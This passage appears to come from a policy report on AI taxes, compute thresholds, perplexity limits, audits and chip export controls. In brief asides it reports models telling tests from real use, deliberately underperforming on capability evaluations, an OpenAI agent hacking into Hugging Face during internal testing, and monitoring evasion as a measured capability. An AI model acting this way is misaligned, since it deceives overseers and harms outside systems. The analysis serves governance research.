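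Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a tax on data centres' energy use, but has not named a rate. In a *Time* article, reproduced by her office in *Warren for TIME* (2026), she would spend the money on health care, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. She separately calls for regulation to protect against AI's worst harms, such as cyberattacks on the financial system.

### A tax on tokens

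The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August, would tax large AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the tax would be 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and would increase as unemployment rises. The tax would therefore begin before any mass unemployment, and an ordinary recession would also raise it.

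The tax would fund a new federal agency to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. In the same statement, the computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of workers. But 3% of Anthropic's revenue, at its recent rate of $68 billion a year, would be about $2 billion even with low unemployment, if all of that revenue were taxable.

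In an article republished by his office, Rep. Greg Casar explains that he favours taxing tokens because AI companies already count them to bill their customers. The bill would mostly tax revenue, because the token charge exceeds the revenue charge only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. For models that anyone can download, the company running the model would pay, but only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, so officials would have to work out why each company had adopted it.

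The tax would partly offset the advantage that payroll tax gives to automation. OnLabor reports that Bill Gates supports taxing AI tokens and robots for this reason. American employers pay 7.65% payroll tax on most salaries, so a $100,000 employee costs them $107,650 before benefits. If an AI service cost $100,000 and its seller passed on the full 3% tax, the price would rise by $3,000, closing about two-fifths of the $7,650 gap.

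Job losses may also involve an externality. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that companies replacing workers with AI ignore the sales that other companies lose when those workers have less to spend. This could justify a corrective tax on automation, but not one that varies with how dangerous a model is.

### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts issue enough new shares to a public fund to give it half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, which would halve its existing owners' stakes. The bill covers AI data centres, the chips in them, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate the AI part.

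*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give each American more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make these payments, but unprofitable developers are unlikely to pay dividends, so it is unclear where the cash would come from.

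Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but companies would also owe the fund an equal number of shares whenever they issued more. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first payment, so the fund's half is worth $100 billion. Investors then put in $20 billion. The fund receives as many new shares as they do, so it still owns half of the company, which is now worth $220 billion. The fund has gained $10 billion without paying anything, at the expense of the earlier private owners. This requirement could slow developers that depend on investors' money. They could borrow instead, but the debt would leave them less able to pay for any harm they caused.

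Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and his proposal, unlike the other major tax proposals, could give the government direct influence over dangerous releases. A seven-member commission, with public safety among its goals, would vote the shares and choose directors. Shareholders could not sue the directors for putting safety ahead of profit.

However, a government that owned $7 trillion of AI shares and made yearly payments from them would have a strong financial reason not to slow AI down. The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies' conduct. In Gan's race model, a slowdown by one company reduced the risk much less than a common rule did, so this ban could prevent the most useful kind of slowdown.

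Sanders's bill has been in the Senate Finance Committee since June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. All these federal bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in January.

### Credits and taxes meant for safety

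*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes linking taxes to safety more directly, starting with a credit for safety research. Suppose a developer already spends $1 billion a year on safety, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $1.1 billion. The government gives up $220 million in tax to obtain $100 million of extra research. A credit that covered only the increase would cost the government $20 million. Either credit is worth little to a developer without profits to tax, unless the government pays it in cash.

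Companies might also relabel ordinary work as safety research, which Arbel calls "safety-washing". Much of the work serves both safety and commercial purposes, since a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. Arbel would have tax officials demand detailed records and draw on their experience judging claims for ordinary research credits. They could also require companies to publish the research, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its minimum shares of compute.

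Arbel's proposed tax credit for buyers of certified AI products resembles existing tax incentives for energy efficiency. It could reward companies for making products more reliable. But customers are often not the people most at risk. Someone who buys a reliable chatbot may not care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, so a useful certificate would have to cover that danger too.

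Arbel proposes corrective taxes, surcharges and the loss of earlier tax benefits for unsafe development. A corrective tax requires an estimate of the risk, and may not produce the best outcome if developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Taking back tax benefits requires only a finding that the company broke a safety rule. By the earlier calculation, the immediate deduction on $100 billion of servers is worth about $2.9 billion to a profitable company. Losing it would in effect be a penalty, far larger than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but its size would depend on how much equipment the company had bought rather than how dangerous its conduct was.

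Faivre and Cen discuss lower tax rates for companies whose systems pass safety tests. If the normal rate were 2% of revenue and the reduced rate 1%, passing would save a developer with $50 billion in revenue $500 million a year. The developer could pass by making its model safer, but also by training the model on questions like those in the test or by submitting a more cautious version than the one it sells. Bengio and colleagues found that models can often distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results even less reliable. A single pass mark also gives a developer no reason to improve once it has passed.

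A government could reduce these problems by keeping the questions secret, testing the version on sale and lowering the tax gradually as scores improve. It could also assign the evaluators itself, as in the Gujarat trial. But a developer that fails the tests can still pay the extra $500 million and release its model, so offering lower rates is a better way to manage everyday faults than catastrophic dangers.

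### A levy that pays for the regulator

A small levy could improve safety by paying people to check developers' work, even if it did not directly change any of the developers' decisions. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a single developer that takes in $50 billion a year would raise $50 million, five times as much. That would pay for 100 expert evaluators if each cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and support. A 1% levy would raise $500 million.

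The government can set a levy's rate to cover the regulator's costs, so it does not need to estimate catastrophic risk. A 0.1% levy would take $1 from every $1,000 of sales, which is unlikely to stop a useful product. Tobacco and drug companies already help pay for the FDA's work. Faivre and Cen point out that such money reliably reaches the regulator only if the law reserves it for that purpose, and Virginia's electricity tax law does not.

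Like a fine based on revenue, a levy on revenue would collect little from a start-up that has sold little. At a rate of 0.1%, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $5 billion in research spending would pay $100,000 if the levy applied to revenue, but $5 million if it applied to research spending. The second amount better reflects how much work the company would create for a regulator. A levy on whichever was larger would cover both companies with high revenue and start-ups that spend heavily on research, though start-ups might classify some of their research spending as something else.

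### Who finally pays

The company that sends the tax to the government may not bear its cost. In a competitive market, buyers bear a share of roughly

s / (s + d),

where s is how strongly supply responds to price and d is how strongly demand does. If a 1% price change alters supply by 2% and demand by 1%, buyers bear two-thirds of the tax, so a 3% tax raises prices by about 2%. If buyers can easily switch to something else and demand changes by 4%, they bear only a third. The market for frontier AI has few sellers, so the formula is only a rough guide.

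Higher prices help a corrective tax work by discouraging customers from using a harmful product. They are a drawback if the tax is meant to share AI's gains, since small businesses and people on low incomes may end up paying. An operator in Virginia may pass the electricity tax on to AI developers and their customers, many of whom live elsewhere. Virginians would then receive revenue paid partly by people in other states. Sanders's initial tax would be harder to pass on, because issuing shares does not make it more expensive to serve another customer. It would fall mainly on shareholders, including employees and people with pensions invested in technology companies.

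### Votes in Congress and public opinion

Taxes have a political advantage over safety rules in the United States. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but tax measures can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim. A levy on AI companies could therefore probably pass this way, but an attached rule requiring tests before release might not.

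Polls suggest that AI taxes are popular. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. A poll by the campaign group Working Families Power found that 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to help workers. Pairing the tax with a popular use of the money may have raised support. Neither result shows whether people would accept higher prices to reduce catastrophic risk.

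Support for AI taxes among politicians and executives does not follow party or industry lines. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley called taxing AI companies "not bad", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks extreme inequality from AI could justify a stronger tax policy. The Republican senator Mike Rounds objects that a tax would slow American AI and send development elsewhere.

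### The case against taxing AI as such

Many economists oppose taxing a particular business tool. Suppose AI can check a hospital's scans for $100, and staff can check them just as accurately for $102. A 3% tax raises the price of AI to $103, so the hospital uses its staff. Society spends $2 more than necessary, and the government collects nothing. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax income or consumption rather than distort how businesses produce things.

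The argument that taxing AI creates a distortion is weaker if payroll tax already makes staff artificially expensive, or if AI harms people outside the transaction, because the tax can then correct a distortion instead. But the tax should match the distortion it corrects, and a general tax on AI would not vary with the harm.

Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs had not come true, and favoured reforms that would make sense whether or not they did. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center also thought it too early to know how disruptive AI would be. If the change comes quickly, waiting could leave the federal government short of money, because about three-quarters of its revenue comes from taxes on labour. A value-added tax, which is on Ramzanali's list, would raise money from consumption whether people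 or machines did the work. It would avoid the need to define AI, but it would not make AI safer.

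## Whether AI activity can be measured and the rules enforced

A tax on AI revenue is much easier to enforce than a limit on existential risk, because companies already report their revenue to tax authorities, while nobody can directly measure the probability of catastrophe. The objection that governments cannot enforce AI rules is therefore stronger against laws that tax or limit something hard to measure.

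| Quantity | Who can observe it | How closely it follows danger | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and, roughly, whoever owns the chips | Loosely, because it ignores better methods and safeguards | Leave some stages out of the count, or train a small model on a larger one's output |
| Share of compute used for research | The developer, from its internal logs | Fairly closely for the speed of progress, but not for the danger of any one model | Record research as safety work or customer service |
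| Tokens sold | The seller, and customers from their bills | Barely | Divide text into fewer tokens, or bundle AI with other products |
| Capability scores | Anyone with full access to the model | Closely, if the tests cover the right dangers | Submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly |
| Assessed risk | Experts with access to the company | Most directly, if the experts are right | Choose lenient assessors, or withhold evidence |

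One advantage of taxes on tokens or revenue is that, as Faivre and Cen point out, companies already know how to file and pay taxes, and governments already know how to audit them. But if a law charged a fixed sum per token, a company that divides 100 words into 150 tokens could switch to longer tokens, divide the same words into 120 and pay 20% less. Taxing the price of the tokens prevents this, but a company could then give its AI away with office software and charge more for the software. Neither tax covers tokens that a developer generates for its own use, such as those produced by the OpenAI agent that hacked into Hugging Face during internal testing.

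Capability scores are closer to what worries regulators, but a test shows only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails to break into a server in 100 attempts might succeed with better instructions or tools. Developers normally want high scores to impress customers, but they would want low ones under a tax or limit based on capability, and most existing tests were not built to catch a developer deliberately lowering its model's scores.

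Risk assessments depend even more on judgment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Suppose the law allows a monthly risk of 1%, and one assessor estimates 0.5% while another estimates 2%. A court deciding on a billion-dollar fine would have to choose between these estimates without an accident to show which was right.

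### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

Training compute is easier to count, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a model that needs C today will need

C × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a dangerous capability currently takes 4 × 10^25. If the requirement halves each year, it falls to 2 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after two. From then on, a developer can build the same model without coming under the law.

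The actual rate has probably been faster. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months, the model in the example reaches the threshold after 16 months instead of 24. The legislature would have to cut the threshold by about 65% a year to keep covering the same capability. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the compute needed was falling fourfold a year, which would bring the model down to the threshold in 12 months.

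Epoch AI's estimate measures how well models predict text, so it leaves out much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

A legislature could start with a low threshold, but that would cover more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and that the threshold would burden smaller developers. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, however, it falls a hundredfold in about four and a half years. The threshold might then be about right for a model as capable as today's leaders. In the meantime, legislators can spare most small companies by adding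 a test of revenue or research spending, as California has done, or they can let a regulator revise the threshold every year.

### Loopholes in SB 27

Lifland and colleagues' main worry about California's SB 27 is that companies will avoid its waiting period by doing research with new models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP.

Published rates of progress alone do not suggest that a company could match recent leading models while staying within a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, it falls by about 40% in six. A new model trained at the threshold would therefore match a six-month-old model trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas leading models use around 10^27. The loophole is serious if progress is now much faster because AI helps with the research, or if training a small model on a larger one's output can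 improve it greatly. A company might also build a small model that is good at AI research and mediocre at everything else.

The exemption also affects the bill's cap on research compute. Only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion a year that brings a developer under the bill, so a company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could escape the cap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

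The measured share of computing used for research can also depend heavily on how a developer chooses to count operations. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips and does all its research on the old ones. If a new chip performs three times as many operations per second, research accounts for 25% of the total. If the company instead counts operations on less precise numbers, at which the new chip is six times as fast, the share falls to 14%, even though half the chips are doing research in both cases. Lifland and colleagues note that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room for such choices.

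In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a standard database of its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose of each. Auditors would check how the company had classified the jobs before it published the totals. In one example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They accept that companies with a strong reason to cheat could get around a basic version, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported.

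Even accurate logs could miss research that start-ups do for a developer. The developer could record the start-ups' use of its newest model as customer service and later buy them or license their discoveries. Officials could count sales to such partners as research, but they might learn of the partnership only afterwards.

The first independently verified reports are not due until October 2028, which may be after the period that the bill is meant to slow. Mowshowitz says another new Californian bill would impose an outright moratorium. A moratorium would spare officials from calculating shares, but they would still have to distinguish training from serving customers, and companies can use the same chips for both.

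### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's leaders would measure the models instead. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

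Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the figures are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach roughly 0.68–0.70. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specific milestone.

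Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would not weaken every time researchers found a better training method, because such a method lowers a model's perplexity even if the compute stays the same.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. The scores come from Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

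| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss on OpenAI's published curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have reflected almost none of the progress in between. Pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.2, so perplexity may be more informative now.

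The other drawbacks concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report.

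Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and the arithmetic is indeed easy, since a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters. But the regulator would also need to test every model on the same text, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on it.

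These criticisms apply to perplexity on its own, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to measure.

Any limit on finished models has another gap, because developers can spend the waiting time finding better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws this point from Anthropic's reply. If efficiency improves fourfold during a one-year halt, the first model afterwards could get four times as much out of the same compute. A cap on research compute would slow those discoveries as well, which is a reason to accept the trouble of auditing it.

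### What outside auditors can verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit might give. At the first, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company instead of a single model. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

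A binding limit gives companies a reason to deceive auditors, so difficulty in verifying companies' claims is a serious problem for enforcement. Compute use is easier to verify than other claims because auditors can compare a company's logs with the number of chips it owns and the electricity they consume. Auditors have no similar physical check on whether a model would behave dangerously.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly adjust their models and software. They recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Anthropic plans something similar in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the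 company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and check figures such as how it divides its compute. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement like this, which is one reason AB 1 proposes making such evaluators compulsory.

Evaluation would cost little. If ten full-time evaluators at each of five developers cost $500,000 each per year, the total would be $25 million a year, which Anthropic takes in about every three hours. Qualified people are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues list the need for audit providers to grow rapidly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges, and Ziosi says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

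Developers worry more about revealing their secrets. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. This matters less for enforcement than for public debate, because a regulator can read evidence that is withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

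### What cloud providers can verify

Many developers rent some of their computing from cloud companies, which already measure it in order to charge for it. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate

compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed × time.

If a customer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud provider, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Reporting that figure would cost the provider almost nothing. It is an upper limit on the number of operations used for training, because some of the chips may have been running models for users.

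A cloud provider cannot easily tell what its chips are calculating unless the customer lets it inspect the work. A customer could also divide its computing among several providers, none of which would see the total. Some providers are unreliable sources of information because they have a financial stake in AI development. Google both rents out computing and develops frontier models, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

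### Data centres and chips abroad

A small tax on electricity or water is unlikely to make a company move an existing data centre abroad. Virginia's tax costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $9.6 million a year, while the building and its chips may cost several billion. A small tax could more easily influence where a company builds its next data centre.

Governments can reduce this leakage by taxing AI services sold to domestic customers, wherever the servers are, much as the American tax on CFCs covered imported electronics. A limit on training could also apply to any company that does business in the country, but officials would then depend on records from foreign data centres that they have no power to inspect.

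Chip smuggling shows how hard it is for a government to control where computing takes place. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, changing the rules several times. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is evidence of how little officials know about the scale of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

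These quantities are large enough to train large AI models. At $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips. Under the same speed assumptions as before, 3,000 chips could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in under 100 days. If one developer had all 140,000 chips in the middle estimate, it could match the training compute of Grok 4 in a little over 100 days, although smuggled chips go to many buyers.

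The controls still have some effect despite smuggling. Smuggled chips cost more, come without the manufacturer's normal support, and are difficult to gather in one place by the hundreds of thousands. This is probably one reason China's largest known AI data centre has a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American one, and limits on China's own chip production are probably another. Chinese companies have also obtained computing power without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in other countries.

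Some American legislators want to require exported chips to have a way of verifying roughly where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This check could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had been moved to northern China. It would not show who was using the chip or what for, and it would not help with chips that smugglers have already delivered.

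### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, are harder to control than chips. A user can run one on private or rented machines without buying tokens, and copying it costs almost nothing. A tax on the developer's sales or a limit on its customers' usage would not cover this use. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

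Rules that apply before a model is published can work for domestic developers. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European regulator cannot stop those companies from publishing. It can prohibit domestic businesses from using the models, and it could enforce that ban reasonably well against banks and hospitals, but hardly against a criminal working alone.

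How much open-weight models undermine a rule depends on how far they lag behind the best models. If they are a year behind, rules for frontier developers can give a country a year to repair software flaws or improve its defences before everyone has the same capability, but the rules cannot prevent it from spreading eventually.

### How much it helps that few companies are involved

Supporters of regulation reply that governments have to watch only a few companies and supply chains. This is largely true at the frontier. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. The chips, cooling and other equipment would need around 400 megawatts, as much as a large town. Nobody can hide such a site from the electricity company or from satellites. A handful of firms design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them.

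Inspectors also have to know what the chips are being used for. They cannot tell from a satellite image whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, or whether the work is safety research or the development of a more powerful successor. To find out, the government needs people and records inside the company. It cannot get them from a foreign developer whose government refuses.

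Detecting dangerous training by the size of the machines it requires also becomes harder as algorithms improve. A training run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days needs about 2,900 chips and four megawatts, which would fit inside an ordinary commercial building. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a run of that size could match what now takes 290,000 chips in about four and a half years, and faster chips would reduce the number needed further. A government that relies on this method therefore has only a few years to develop others.
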